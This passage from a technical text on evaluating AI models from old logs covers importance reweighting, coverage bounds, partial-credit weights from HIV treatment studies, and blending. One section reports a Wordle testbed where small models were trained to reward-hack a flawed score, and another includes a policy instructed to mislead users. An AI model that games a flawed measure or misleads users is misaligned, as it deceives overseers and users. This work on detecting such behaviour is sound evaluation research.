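Landesberg and Narayan tested reweighting on 4,961 opening messages from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. The old model was Llama 3.3 70B with a standard system prompt. They compared it with an identical copy with a different random seed, the same model with another system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a version instructed to confuse and mislead users. All five answered every message. GPT-5 scored every response for quality, and they used those scores as the ground truth. A much cheaper model, GPT-4.1 nano, was the judge.

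The study tested 13 estimators with five sample sizes, five fractions of labelled responses and 50 random seeds, for 16,250 runs in all. It measured average quality, not harm. The documentation for *CJE*, the software that accompanies the study, describes the experiment as a comparison with a reference model, not a validation against human judgement.

Each weight applied to the exact text of a whole response. This table gives the effective sample size as a percentage of the logs, before and after stabilising the weights.

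| New policy | Raw effective sample size | After stabilising |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 26.2% | 99.0% |
| Different system prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% |
| Deliberately unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% |

For the changed policies, the raw figures correspond to about 20 to 35 responses out of 4,961. Rewording the system prompt reduced coverage about as much as switching to a model nearly six times as large.

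The identical copy is the most informative case because all its weights should have been exactly 1. The drop in its effective sample size from 100% to 26% must come from errors in the probabilities. Landesberg and Narayan calculated these by feeding each logged response back through the model and recording the probability of each token. They suggest that the causes may include differences in how the text was split into tokens and variation between identical requests to the hosting service. If the errors in the log probabilities were roughly normal, an effective sample size of 26% would mean that a typical weight was wrong by a factor of about three.

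This happened after Landesberg and Narayan had removed 39 of the original 5,000 prompts for missing or inconsistent probabilities, so basic consistency checks were not enough. A developer can run the same test on its own logs by recalculating the old model's probabilities and dividing them by the recorded ones. Any spread in those ratios is measurement error. Outside evaluators may not be able to run this test. At the time of the study, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not offer such calculations for their chat models, and Fireworks AI was the only hosting service Landesberg and Narayan found that did so reliably for open models.

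### Why stabilising the weights did not help

The stabilising procedure assumes that the weights rise or fall steadily with the judge's score. It sorts the responses by score and produces two sets of weights, one rising and one falling, by averaging neighbouring weights wherever they break the pattern. It can add a third set in which every weight is 1. It then mixes the sets in the proportions that minimise the estimate's variance, pulls the mixed weights towards 1 if they still vary too much, and rescales them to average 1.

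This raised the effective sample size of the changed policies to between 82% and 95%. But the estimator ordered pairs of policies correctly only 47% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The raw weights gave the correct order 38% of the time, and grading fresh responses from each policy gave it 94% of the time.

The stabilised estimator nevertheless had a low average error, 0.025 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.160 for the raw weights. Estimates from fresh responses had about the same error, 0.022 to 0.026. The stabilised estimator's error may have been low because its estimates had shifted towards the old model's average. If the policies are of similar quality, that average is a reasonable estimate for each of them, but it can't be used to rank them.

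There is a way to test this. When the weights average 1, the estimate equals the raw average of the logs, $\bar y$, plus the covariance between the weights and the outcomes. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and the effective sample size determines the standard deviation of the weights. So

$$|\hat V-\bar y|\;\le\; s_y\sqrt{\frac{n}{\text{ESS}}-1},$$

where $s_y$ is the standard deviation of the outcomes. The closer the effective sample size is to $n$, the closer the estimate must be to the old model's value.

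The unhelpful policy, for example, had a true quality of at most about 0.48, compared with about 0.75 for the other policies. Scores between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.75 have a standard deviation of at most 0.43. With an effective sample size of 84.6%, the estimate could differ from the old average by at most about 0.19, so it could not fall below 0.56. The stabilised weights therefore could not have produced the right answer for this policy, whatever the responses contained.

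The ranking results support the same conclusion. Four of the ten pairs involved the unhelpful policy, so an estimator that always ranked it last and guessed the rest would score 70% on average. The stabilised estimator scored 47%, so it often ranked a model that deliberately misled people above one that didn't. The average error does not reflect these mistakes because Landesberg and Narayan excluded the unhelpful policy from that measure.

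Drift towards the old value therefore explains the results well, and the drift would be worse when estimating harm. In the running example, the old harm rate is 0.39% and the harm labels have a standard deviation of 0.062. With an effective sample size of 95%, no set of weights averaging 1 could give an estimate above 1.8%, although the new model's true rate is 2.4%. A developer who smooths the weights until the effective sample size looks high enough may also remove the change they want to measure.

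The stabilised estimator's confidence intervals contained the true value 99% of the time, but they were about ten times as wide as those from fresh responses and spanned roughly half of the quality scale.

### A minimum error for reweighting

Bad probabilities were only part of the problem. Landesberg and Narayan also derive a lower limit on the standard error that applies even when every weight is correct. For any set $T$ of requests and responses,

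$$\text{SE}\;\ge\;\frac{\sigma_T}{\sqrt n}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt\beta}\cdot\sqrt{1+\chi^2}.$$

$\alpha$ is the share of the new model's output that falls in $T$, and $\beta$ is the share of the old model's. The factor $\sigma_T/\sqrt n$ is ordinary sampling noise, where $\sigma_T$ is the smallest standard deviation of the outcome for any case in $T$. The factor $\alpha/\sqrt\beta$ is the penalty for poor coverage. A fraction $\beta$ of the logs represents a fraction $\alpha$ of the new model's output, so the average weight in $T$ is $\alpha/\beta$. The last factor is 1 if all the weights in $T$ are equal and grows as they become more uneven.

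Let $T$ be full help in the running example. Then $\alpha$ is 0.1, $\beta$ is 0.01, and $\sigma_T$ is 0.4 because 20% of these cases end in harm. All full answers have the same weight, so the last factor is 1. The minimum standard error is 0.4 × 0.1 / √(0.01 × 10,000), or 0.40 percentage points. The actual standard error is 0.46 points. If the old model had given full help once in 1,000 requests, the minimum would have been 1.3 percentage points, more than half of the 2.4% estimate.

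The formula is less informative about harm that is visible in the text. If the response completely determines the label, $\sigma_T$ is zero and so is the limit, although the actual error may be large. The limit also applies only to estimators that use the true weights. Stabilised weights can have a smaller standard error because they introduce bias, as the 0.025 average error shows. Landesberg and Narayan therefore overstate the limit when they call it a floor that no estimator can overcome.

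They measure coverage as the share of the old model's responses that fall in the region typical of the new model, which is $\beta$ for a particular choice of $T$. The share was 80% for the identical copy, 49% for the different system prompt, 26% for the unhelpful policy and 19% for the larger model. They recommend against relying on reweighted logs when the share is below 70%.

The 70% threshold is a rule of thumb. None of the four policies had coverage between 49% and 80%, so this experiment gives little evidence about where the threshold should be. Low coverage also seems to have been the smaller part of the problem. Landesberg and Narayan estimate that the standard errors for the changed policies were 24 to 61 times too large. In their formula, 19% coverage can account for a factor of only 2.3, so most of the inflation would have to come from uneven weights inside the typical region.

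A more basic problem is that the new model's typical answers may not cause most of its harm. In the running example, refusals and guarded help make up 90% of the new model's answers and 99% of the old model's. If those answers count as the typical region, coverage is 99%, even though full help causes 83% of the new model's harm. Coverage would rise to 100% if the old model never gave full help. A developer concerned with harm should choose $T$ to be the dangerous answers and count how many of them the logs contain.

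### Length and the choice of match

In a separate simulation, Landesberg and Narayan found that coverage can fall quickly as texts get longer. They generated sequences of 25 to 400 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000, with exact probabilities for both policies. For medium and large differences between the policies, coverage fell from above 80% at 25 tokens to below 1% at 400. The error of the reweighted estimate grew by a factor of 20 to 50, while the error from fresh samples stayed at about 0.01. Coverage stayed above 70% beyond 100 tokens only with the smallest difference.

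This shows that bad probabilities aren't the only reason exact-text weights fail, but it doesn't show that old logs are useless for long responses. The outcome in the simulation depended only on the first token, plus random noise. An analyst who knew this could have used the ratio for the first token alone, and the response's length wouldn't have mattered. Matching by response type relies on the same idea.

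The Chatbot Arena experiment also did not test weights based on response types. Landesberg and Narayan accept that reweighting may still work for short outputs, very small changes to a model, or a choice between a few tools, but they have dropped it from the current version of their software. It is available only in an older release that they no longer develop.

### Grading fresh responses

The method that did best in the study uses no old responses from other policies. The new model answers the same messages, the cheap judge scores every answer, and the expensive grader labels a random sample. A curve fitted to that sample converts the judge's scores, and optionally response length, into predicted labels. The estimate is the average prediction, corrected by the average prediction error in the labelled sample.

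The conversion improves the confidence intervals more than the ranking. The raw judge scores ranked 91% of pairs correctly, but their 95% confidence intervals never contained the true average. With the conversion and intervals that allowed for errors in the fitted curve, about 95% of the intervals contained it. At the full sample size, with labels for 5% of the old model's responses, the method ranked 99% of pairs correctly. Evaluating all five policies this way cost about $4, compared with $55 for labelling everything.

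Adding the old logs to the fresh responses did not help. An estimator using only the fresh responses ranked 94% of pairs correctly. Adding the old logs lowered this to 78% with raw weights and left it at 94% with stabilised weights.

Reusing one curve for several policies is risky because a new policy may produce answers that the judge scores wrongly. Landesberg and Narayan check for this by labelling 50 to 200 responses from each new policy and testing whether the average prediction error is zero. The unhelpful policy failed the test because the converted scores overstated its quality by 0.31. In a second experiment, on programming problems, GPT-4o mini overrated its own code by 0.065.

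The documentation for *CJE* describes the closest thing to a human check, a reanalysis of 29,511 health-related judgements by physicians. Two judges overstated the pass rate by 13 and 24.5 percentage points. After calibration on 5% of the labels, the estimates were within about 2 points of the full result. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because it comes from one random split of existing data.

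An audit of 50 to 200 labels is also small for rare harms. At a harm rate of 2.4%, it would contain about one to five harmful responses on average. Landesberg and Narayan warn that a judge can pass the test on average and still be wrong in subgroups or at the extremes of the scale, where serious harm is likely to be. A developer whose old logs cover the new model poorly also can't use this method instead to estimate harm that happens after the conversation.

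### Poor coverage as a warning sign

If a new model has changed so much that the old logs can't evaluate it, that might itself be a reason for concern. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* investigates this for reward hacking, in which a model improves its score on a flawed measure while getting worse at the real task. The author had a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, play Wordle, a game of guessing a hidden word from coloured clues. The game allowed only 156 words, so the author could calculate the probability of every guess exactly.

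The flawed score gave more credit for a correct letter in the wrong place than for one in the right place. The true score rewarded solving the game quickly. Seven attempts to produce hacking through reinforcement learning failed, so the author trained the hacking models to imitate a scripted program that exploited the flawed score. The logs were 2,000 games played by an ordinary version of the model, with 15% of guesses chosen at random. Every allowed word therefore had a positive probability of being guessed, so the overlap condition held.

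The table below gives the effective sample size as a share of the games. "Unfamiliar guesses" are words the old policy chose only through random exploration. The last two columns show the self-normalised estimate of the flawed score and the score the policy actually achieved.

| New policy | Effective sample size | Unfamiliar guesses | Estimate | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly different training | 0.64 | 5% | 0.397 | 0.385–0.401 |
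| Trained on the flawed score, not hacking | 0.48 | 2% | 0.396 | 0.382 |
| Worse on both scores | 0.12 | 12% | 0.365 | 0.355 |
| Better on both scores | 0.03 | 1% | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| Hacker, lightly trained | 0.00 | 16% | 0.321 | 0.443 |
| Hacker that solved more games | 0.00 | 15% | 0.507 | 0.524 |
| Hacker, heavily trained | 0.00 | 15% | 0.525 | 0.525 |

The author had decided in advance to treat any effective sample size below 0.05 as unreliable. All three hackers fell below this threshold, but so did the policy that had genuinely improved, while the policy that had simply got worse passed. Another policy, whose apparent hacking disappeared when the author repeated the training, also fell below it, at 0.00. A very low effective sample size therefore indicated that a policy had moved far from the old one, but not whether the change was bad.

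Three of the four policies below the reliability threshold still had estimates within 0.02 of the actual score. Luck probably played a part, since all the actual scores were between 0.35 and 0.53.

The hackers also show how the average weight behaves when answers are possible but rare. For the hacker that solved more games, the largest weight was 64 and the effective sample size was below 0.5% of the games, so the average weight was no more than 0.32. Its unnormalised estimate was 0.194, far below the actual 0.524. For the lightly trained hacker, a single game had a weight of 2,041. In a set of 2,000 games, that game alone raises the average weight by about 1, so the average could look normal or even high when the logs contain almost no useful data. Developers should therefore check the largest weight's share of the total as well as the average.

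To separate the effect of hacking from that of distance, the author adjusted the sampling temperature of a harmless policy until its weights varied about as much as those of the hacker that solved more games. The author then compared six diagnostics across 20 subsets of the logs. Several, including the effective sample size, distinguished the two policies perfectly. None of the six, however, tracked the gap between the flawed score and the true score clearly better than it tracked distance, which the author required of a sign of hacking. Even a good diagnostic would have had trouble passing this test, because the author estimated the gap with the same unstable weights.

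The share of unfamiliar guesses separated the policies better. It was 5% or less for all the harmless policies, 12% for the degraded one and at least 15% for the hackers. This explains the result for the genuinely improved policy, which combined familiar words in a different way. However, this measure would miss a hacker that kept to familiar words and would cast suspicion on a harmless policy with unusual preferences, and the experiment included neither. All the hackers exploited the same flaw, and the estimates came from one random seed and a very small model, so the pattern may not hold in a system that writes free text.

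Before release, a developer can calculate a similar share without harm labels by running the new model on old requests and counting the answers that the old model would be very unlikely to give. For free text, the developer would have to count kinds of answer rather than exact responses. In the running example, full help would immediately show up as one of these unlikely kinds.

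## Giving partial credit to logs that do not match

When few logs match what the new model would do, an analyst can give the other logs a small weight. Si and colleagues developed two ways to do this for dynamic treatment regimes, which are rules for treating a chronic disease over several visits. A rule might be to start an HIV drug if a patient's CD4 count (a measure of immune cells) is at most 350, and to give treatment six months later if the count is at most 450. Strict-match weights exclude from the estimate any patient whose treatment departed from the rule at even one visit.

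Generalized compatibility weighting counts every departure as a fraction of a match, while bootstrap compatibility windowing counts a departure as a full match only if the patient's measurement was close to the threshold.

### A fraction of a match

At stage $t$, let $d_t$ be the treatment that the rule recommends, $a_t$ the treatment the patient received, and $p_t$ the probability, given the patient's history, of receiving the recommended one. Generalized compatibility weighting replaces the strict 0-or-1 match with the score

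$$m_t=\mathbb{1}\{a_t=d_t\}+\gamma_t\,\mathbb{1}\{a_t\neq d_t\},\qquad 0<\gamma_t<1,$$

and divides it by its average value:

$$w_t=\frac{m_t}{D_t},\qquad D_t=p_t+\gamma_t(1-p_t).$$

A patient's weight is the product of their stage weights. Dividing by $D_t$ makes the stage weights average 1 among patients with the same history. If $\gamma_t$ is 0, $D_t$ equals $p_t$ and the formula gives the strict-match weight.

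Counting departures as partial matches introduces a bias, which Si and colleagues work out exactly:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V]-V(d)=\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\theta)\,(h_{\neg d}-h_d)\big],\qquad \theta=\prod_t\frac{p_t}{D_t}.$$

Here $h_d$ is a patient's expected outcome under the rule, and $h_{\neg d}$ is a weighted average of the expected outcomes under all other sequences of treatment. $\theta$ is the share of the total weight on patients who followed the rule throughout. The bias is therefore the share of weight on everyone else, multiplied by the difference between the two expected outcomes.

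To control the bias, Si and colleagues limit that share to a small number $\varepsilon$ and divide it equally among the $T$ stages. Their algorithm sets

$$\gamma_t=\frac{\varepsilon_t\,p_t}{(1-\varepsilon_t)(1-p_t)},\qquad \varepsilon_t=\frac{\varepsilon}{T},\qquad \varepsilon=c\,n^{-k}.$$

Their main simulations use $c=1$ and $k=0.5$, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.07 for 200 patients and 0.01 for 10,000. They prove that the estimate converges to the rule's true value as the data grow. This result requires that $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, outcomes are bounded, the analyst has the right model of the treatment probabilities, and the usual assumptions hold, including overlap.

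### What the formula does in one stage

With a single stage, $D$ simplifies to $p/(1-\varepsilon)$. A matched case gets a weight of $(1-\varepsilon)/p$, and an unmatched case gets $\varepsilon/(1-p)$. The average weighted outcome in context $x$ is then

$$p\cdot\frac{1-\varepsilon}{p}\,h(x,d)+(1-p)\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{1-p}\,h(x,\neg d)=(1-\varepsilon)\,h(x,d)+\varepsilon\,h(x,\neg d).$$

This is the outcome of a different policy, one that follows the new rule with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise acts as the old model did in the logged cases where it departed from that rule.

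Suppose the new model in the running example always gave full help, which the old model gave 1% of the time. The true harm rate would be 20%. With 10,000 logs, the default $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, so the weight of a full answer falls from 100 to 99 and every other log gets a weight of about 0.01. The estimate is 19.8%. Adding the other 9,900 logs only lowers the standard error from 4.47 to 4.42 percentage points and raises the effective sample size from 100 to 102.

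The formula makes $\gamma$ proportional to the odds of a match. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, an unmatched case counts as 0.09 of a match if matches make up 90% of the logs, 0.01 if they make up half, and 0.0001 if they make up 1%. Unmatched cases get the least credit when matches are scarcest because there are then so many unmatched cases that even a small $\gamma$ would make them outweigh the matches.

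At the other extreme, the formula can give unmatched logs too much credit. If the old model gave the recommended answer 99.5% of the time, $\gamma$ would be about 2, and an unmatched log would count about twice as much as a matched one. The definition requires $\gamma$ to be below 1, but the published algorithm doesn't enforce this, so an analyst should add a cap.

A fixed $\gamma$ has a much larger effect on the weights. With $\gamma=0.2$, the largest weight in the full-help example is $1/(0.01+0.2\times0.99)$, or 4.8 instead of 100. But the 100 full answers now carry only 4.8% of the total weight. The estimated harm rate is 1.1%, with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, while the true rate is 20%.

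A fixed $\gamma$ would also hide a complete lack of coverage. If the old model had never given full help, every log would count as 0.2 of a match, and dividing by a $D$ of 0.2 would give each log a weight of 1. The estimate would then equal the old model's harm rate, and the check on the average weight would not detect the problem because that average would be 1.

In both versions, the credit for a log that does not match does not depend on which answer the old model gave. If the new model always gives full help, a refusal and a guarded answer in the same context get the same credit, even though the guarded answer is closer to full help.

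### Blending the weights of a random model

These formulas compare each log with a single recommended answer. For a new model that samples its answers, the analyst can instead define a policy that uses the new model with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the old model with probability $\varepsilon$. Dividing its probabilities by the old model's gives a blended weight:

$$w_\varepsilon=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\pi(a\mid x)+\varepsilon\,\pi_0(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}=(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}+\varepsilon.$$

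The expected estimate is a mixture of the two harm rates:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w_\varepsilon y]=(1-\varepsilon)\,V(\pi)+\varepsilon\,V(\pi_0).$$

McClean, Díaz and Levis study similar policies for medical treatment in *Longitudinal weighted and trimmed treatment effects with flip interventions*. Patients who would have received the target treatment anyway still receive it, and the others are switched to it with some probability. If that probability is always $1-\varepsilon$, the result is the same mixture of the target rule and the old policy.

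McClean and colleagues also let the switching probability depend on the patient. For example, it could be the old policy's probability of giving that patient the target treatment, so nobody is switched to a treatment they could never have received. This avoids the need for overlap but estimates the harm rate of a different policy. In the full-help example, that policy would give full help only 2% of the time, and its harm rate would be 0.59%.

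McClean and colleagues emphasise that someone could carry out such policies in practice. A developer does something similar in a gradual release, when it sends some requests to the new model and the rest to the old one. If the new model in the original running example handled 20% of requests, chosen at random, then $\varepsilon$ would be 0.8. The blended estimate would be 0.79%, with a standard error of 0.14 percentage points, and would be unbiased for the harm rate at that stage of the release.

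However, a blend is an estimate of the new model's own harm rate that is biased towards the old model's rate. This table shows the effect in the running example, where the true rate is 2.4%. Mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias.

| ε | Largest weight | Average estimate | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) | Change in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.40% | 0 | 0.46 | – |
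| 0.01 | 9.91 | 2.38% | −0.02 | 0.45 | −2% |
| 0.05 | 9.55 | 2.30% | −0.10 | 0.44 | −4% |
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 2.20% | −0.20 | 0.42 | +3% |
| 0.2 | 8.2 | 2.00% | −0.40 | 0.38 | +46% |

The best $\varepsilon$ here is about 0.04, and it reduces the mean squared error by only 4%. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the bias is larger than the standard error, and a 95% confidence interval would contain the true rate only about 81% of the time. But the effective sample size would rise from 4,640 to 5,750, so a developer who relied on it would think the estimate had improved.

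The gains are small because blending adds no information about the new model. The blended estimate is $1-\varepsilon$ times the ordinary estimate plus $\varepsilon$ times the raw harm rate in the logs, so anyone who has the blended estimate and the raw rate can recover the ordinary estimate. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, subtracting 0.2 × 0.39% from 2.00% and dividing by 0.8 gives the ordinary estimate of 2.4%, with its original standard error.

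Even with blending, the average weight falls below 1 when coverage is missing. If the old model could never have produced 10% of the new model's answers, the average would be 0.92 with $\varepsilon=0.2$, compared with 0.90 without blending. Because blending shrinks this shortfall, the average is easier to interpret as a coverage check before blending.

### Very large weights

Blending reduces a very large weight only in proportion to $\varepsilon$, which is rarely enough. In the earlier example, where one harmful full answer had a weight of 10,000, setting $\varepsilon=0.05$ lowers the weight only to 9,500 and the estimate only from 100.4% to 95%.

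Metelli, Russo and Restelli, in *Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting*, use a more flexible average of the importance weight and 1:

$$w_{\varepsilon,s}=\big((1-\varepsilon)\,w^s+\varepsilon\big)^{1/s}.$$

Setting $s=1$ gives the ordinary blend. With $s=-1$, no weight can exceed $1/\varepsilon$, so the method limits large weights much as clipping does, but smoothly. Metelli and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings and enough data, large errors are about as rare as for an average of normally distributed data.

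That guarantee doesn't make the estimate accurate when there is almost nothing to reweight. With $s=-1$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the harmful full answer has a weight of just under 20 and the estimate is about 0.6%, which is more plausible than 95% but only a quarter of the true 2.4%.

Metelli and colleagues also caution against relying on mean squared error when a few weights are very large, and prefer a limit on the error that holds with high probability. In this setting, mean squared error depends mostly on the few possible sets of logs that contain a harmful full answer, so it is a poor guide to the result a developer is likely to get.

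They prove that such a limit can't be arbitrarily small, whatever the estimator. Let $I$ be the mean squared importance weight, and suppose it is at least 3. For outcomes between −1 and 1, there is always some case in which the error is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{I\,\log(1/\delta)}{6n}}$$

with probability at least $\delta$. In the example where the new model always gives full help, $I$ is 100. With 10,000 logs and a probability of 5%, the formula gives 0.07, or 3.5 percentage points for a harm rate, since harm labels have half the range. The proof constructs a case where the logs might contain no example of an answer that the new model gives regularly.

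### Accepting cases near a threshold

Bootstrap compatibility windowing is more selective about which departures to accept. Suppose a rule is to treat patients whose measurement $x$ is at most $\psi$. The method counts a patient as following the rule if

$$(x\le\psi+\delta^u\ \text{and treated})\quad\text{or}\quad(x>\psi-\delta^l\ \text{and untreated}).$$

If the threshold is a CD4 count of 350 and both windows are 10, a treated patient at 355 counts as a match. As with strict weights, a matched patient's weight is 1 divided by the probability of the treatment they received. Si and colleagues recommend a maximum window of 2% to 5% of the measurement's range, so that the added patients are clinically similar to those who followed the rule.

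The data determine the window's size within that limit. For each candidate size, the analyst resamples the patients many times with replacement (the bootstrap) and recalculates the estimate. The method then chooses the size that minimises

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\delta)+\lambda\,\widehat{\mathrm{Bias}}(\delta)^2,$$

where the estimated bias is the average bootstrap estimate minus the strict-match estimate from the original data. The default is $\lambda=1$, while $\lambda=0$ ignores bias altogether. When matches are rare, this comparison is less reliable because the strict-match estimate is itself very uncertain.

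The proof of consistency assumes that the chosen window shrinks to zero as the data grow. Si and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because strict weights become more stable with more data, which reduces the need for a window. That argument is weaker when $\lambda=0$, because the procedure then does nothing to limit bias.

Patients inside the window count as matches whichever treatment they received, so their weights average 2 instead of 1. Half of their total weight comes from patients who received the treatment the rule would not assign. In the first simulation below, about 4% of patients have a baseline CD4 count within 10 of the best threshold, so without self-normalisation this stage alone would inflate the estimate by about 4%. Si and colleagues use the self-normalised version, which corrects the total weight but still counts these patients twice as heavily as others.

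The method works best when treatment makes little difference near the threshold. The best rule in the first simulation meets this condition because the benefit of treatment falls to zero at its threshold. More generally, a threshold that maximises a single outcome usually lies where treating and not treating are equally good.

A threshold for refusing requests is different because it trades harm against usefulness. Suppose a system refuses requests that a classifier scores as too risky. At a well-chosen cutoff, helping may do noticeably more harm than refusing, which the developer accepts because the help is useful. Counting refusals as help would then underestimate harm even for requests right at the cutoff.

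In the worst case, a window can hide the entire change. Suppose the old system refused every request with a score above 0.50, and the new one will refuse only those above 0.55. A window of 0.05 counts the old refusals between the two cutoffs as matches, so every log has a weight of 1 and the estimate equals the old harm rate. Strict weights would average below 1, which would at least show that some logs don't match.

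### Simulated patients

Si and colleagues first simulated HIV patients going through two treatment decisions. They created 500 datasets of each size and evaluated 5,751 rules, each with a different pair of CD4 thresholds. The table shows averages across the rules. The rank correlation measures how well the estimates order the rules, with 1 being perfect.

| Patients | Weights | Variance | Effective sample size | Rank correlation |
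|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Strict match | 504 | 77 | 0.728 |
| 200 | Generalized compatibility | 399 | 88 | 0.756 |
| 200 | Bootstrap windowing | 485 | 77 | 0.739 |
| 1,000 | Strict match | 104 | 385 | 0.922 |
| 1,000 | Generalized compatibility | 94 | 410 | 0.927 |
| 1,000 | Bootstrap windowing | 102 | 386 | 0.925 |

With 200 patients, generalized compatibility weighting reduced the variance by about 20% and raised the effective sample size by about 15%. With 1,000 patients, the improvements were 10% and 6%. Generalized compatibility weighting reduced the variance for every rule, whereas windowing reduced it for 89% of rules with 200 patients and 66% with 1,000.

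The gain in effective sample size follows almost entirely from the formula. At each stage, the mean squared weight for a given history is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon_t)^2}{p_t}+\frac{\varepsilon_t^2}{1-p_t},$$

and the second term is usually tiny. Two stages therefore multiply the mean squared weight by about $(1-\varepsilon/2)^4$. This predicts gains of 15% for 200 patients and 7% for 1,000, close to those in the simulation. The effective sample size would have risen by about as much if the added patients' outcomes had been random numbers.

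Doubling $c$ to 2 reduced the variance further, to 321 with 200 patients, and raised the rank correlation to 0.781. Choosing windows by variance alone lowered the rank correlation from 0.728 to 0.711 with 200 patients, and from 0.922 to 0.896 with 1,000. The loss did not disappear with more data, which supports the concern about setting $\lambda=0$.

The second simulation had a single decision based on CD4 count and body weight. With 200 patients, generalized compatibility weighting estimated the best CD4 threshold with almost the same typical error as strict weights, 76.7 compared with 77.4. Windowing did worse than strict weights. Si and colleagues think this is because windowing reacted to small local fluctuations in the estimates, since changing the body-weight threshold made little difference to the true outcome.

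Predicting outcomes reduced variance more than relaxing the match did. In the first simulation with 200 patients, adding a model of patients' outcomes to the strict weights reduced the variance from 504 to 283. Adding the outcome model to generalized compatibility weights brought the variance down to 247.

The outcome model doesn't remove the bias from partial matches, however. For one stage, the combined estimator averages

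$$Q(x,d)+w\,\big(y-Q(x,d)\big),$$

where $Q(x,d)$ is the predicted outcome under the recommended treatment. The weights average 1 in every context, so the two predictions cancel on average and the bias is the same as without them. This happens even if the predictions are perfect, because the formula compares an unmatched patient's outcome with the prediction for a treatment they didn't receive. Using $Q(x,a)$, the prediction for the treatment they did receive, inside the brackets would remove the bias if the predictions were right.

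### The HIV trial

Si and colleagues also applied their methods to ACTG 175, a randomised trial of HIV drugs from the early 1990s. They used the 1,043 patients who received zidovudine with either didanosine or zalcitabine and had usable baseline data. The rules gave the zalcitabine combination to patients whose CD4 count and body weight both exceeded certain thresholds, and the didanosine combination to everyone else.

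| Weights | Variance | Effective sample size | Average value of best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict match | 36.6 | 515 | 378.9 |
| Generalized compatibility | 34.6 | 548 | 377.7 |
| Bootstrap windowing | 35.6 | 528 | 379.4 |

All three methods produced similar rules, with a median weight threshold of 95 or 96 kg. Patients weighed 75 kg on average, so the best rule assigned nearly everyone to the didanosine combination. Si and colleagues note that this fits evidence that zalcitabine is more toxic.

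The trial is an easy test because each patient had a 50% chance of receiving either combination, so the strict weights were all close to 2 or 0 and about half of the patients matched any given rule. The formula for the mean squared weight again accounts for the gain in effective sample size, giving 548 when $\varepsilon$ is $1/\sqrt{1{,}043}$, or 0.031. The trial provides little evidence about how the method performs when the old policy rarely took the important action.

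Generalized compatibility weights lowered the estimated value of the best rule by 1.2. The bias formula predicts a drop, because patients who depart from a good rule tend to do worse. The square of that shift is about 1.6, and the average reduction in variance was 2.0, so bias may have offset most of the gain in precision.

### Ranking rules and estimating a rate

Si and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can be biased in small samples, but argue that this has little practical impact because choosing the best regime depends on relative values. For a single choice between two treatments, the algebra supports them. Each patient either follows the rule or receives the other treatment, so the value of a rule and the value of always departing from it add up to the same total $S$ for every rule. The expected estimate is therefore

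$$(1-\varepsilon)\,V(d)+\varepsilon\,\big(S-V(d)\big)=(1-2\varepsilon)\,V(d)+\varepsilon S.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is below one half, a better rule always has a higher expected estimate. In the trial, the average estimates from generalized compatibility weights had a rank correlation of 1.000 with those from strict weights, as expected from this formula.

The same formula shows why partial matches may not improve a ranking either. Without self-normalisation, it holds for the estimates from any one dataset as well as on average, so partial matches can't change the order of the rules. Likewise, if a developer uses the same logs and the same $\varepsilon$ for several new models, blending the weights moves every estimate the same fraction of the way towards the old rate, so their order stays the same. The ranking in the two-stage simulation did improve, but that analysis used self-normalised weights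 and involved more than one decision.

A developer who needs an actual harm rate can't ignore the bias. If the developer's limit for release were 2.1%, it would block the new model based on the ordinary estimate of 2.4% in the running example, but allow it based on the 2.0% estimate from a blend with $\varepsilon=0.2$. Blending underestimates harm whenever the new model is more harmful than the old one, which is when a mistake matters most.

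The bias can be large even when the ranking is good. For the first simulation, Si and colleagues report the variance of the estimated values but not their bias. Their confidence-interval results are for the thresholds, so they don't show whether the intervals for the values are reliable. But the bias for the best rule can be calculated from the simulation's equations. A departure from that rule lowers the value by an average of 145 at the first decision and 364 at the second. With 200 patients, $\varepsilon_t$ is 0.035 at both decisions, so the bias is about −18.

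The bias of −18 is only 1.5% of the rule's value of 1,212, but it is about 0.9 standard errors if the variance for this rule is near the average. The squared bias is 324, about three times the average reduction in variance of 105. Doubling $c$ improved the ranking further but would also double the bias to −36. Partial matches can therefore make the best rule easier to find while making the estimate of its value less accurate.

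With the default $k=0.5$, the bias shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, as does the standard error, so confidence intervals that ignore the bias would remain too optimistic however many patients there were. In the simulation, the bias for the best rule is still about 0.8 standard errors with 1,000 patients.

The default blend does much less damage in the running example. With 10,000 logs, it adds a bias of 0.02 percentage points, about 4% of the standard error, and its mean squared error is 2% lower than with ordinary weights. But the reduction in variance shrinks faster than the squared bias as logs accumulate, so above about 830,000 logs the blend would have a larger mean squared error than ordinary weights.

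Si and colleagues show that the method is sure to reduce the mean squared error in large samples only if $k$ is greater than 1. With 10,000 logs and $c=1$, that means an $\varepsilon$ below 0.0001, which would reduce the mean squared error in the running example by less than 0.02%. For smaller samples, they recommend a $k$ of 1 or less because it reduces the variance more. Whether the mean squared error falls then depends on how different the old and new outcomes are, which a developer estimating a harm rate doesn't know in advance.

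## Weighting old labels by how similar the answers are

A kernel sets the credit for each logged answer by its distance from the new one, which the partial credit in the previous section did not take into account. The credit is largest when the two answers are identical and falls towards zero as they move apart. The idea is easiest to see with drug doses, where distance is a difference in milligrams.

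### Nearby doses

If doctors can prescribe any amount, the chance that a logged dose exactly equals the new rule's dose is zero, so strict matching rejects every patient. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Policy Evaluation and Optimization with Continuous Treatments*, replace the match indicator with a kernel $K$:

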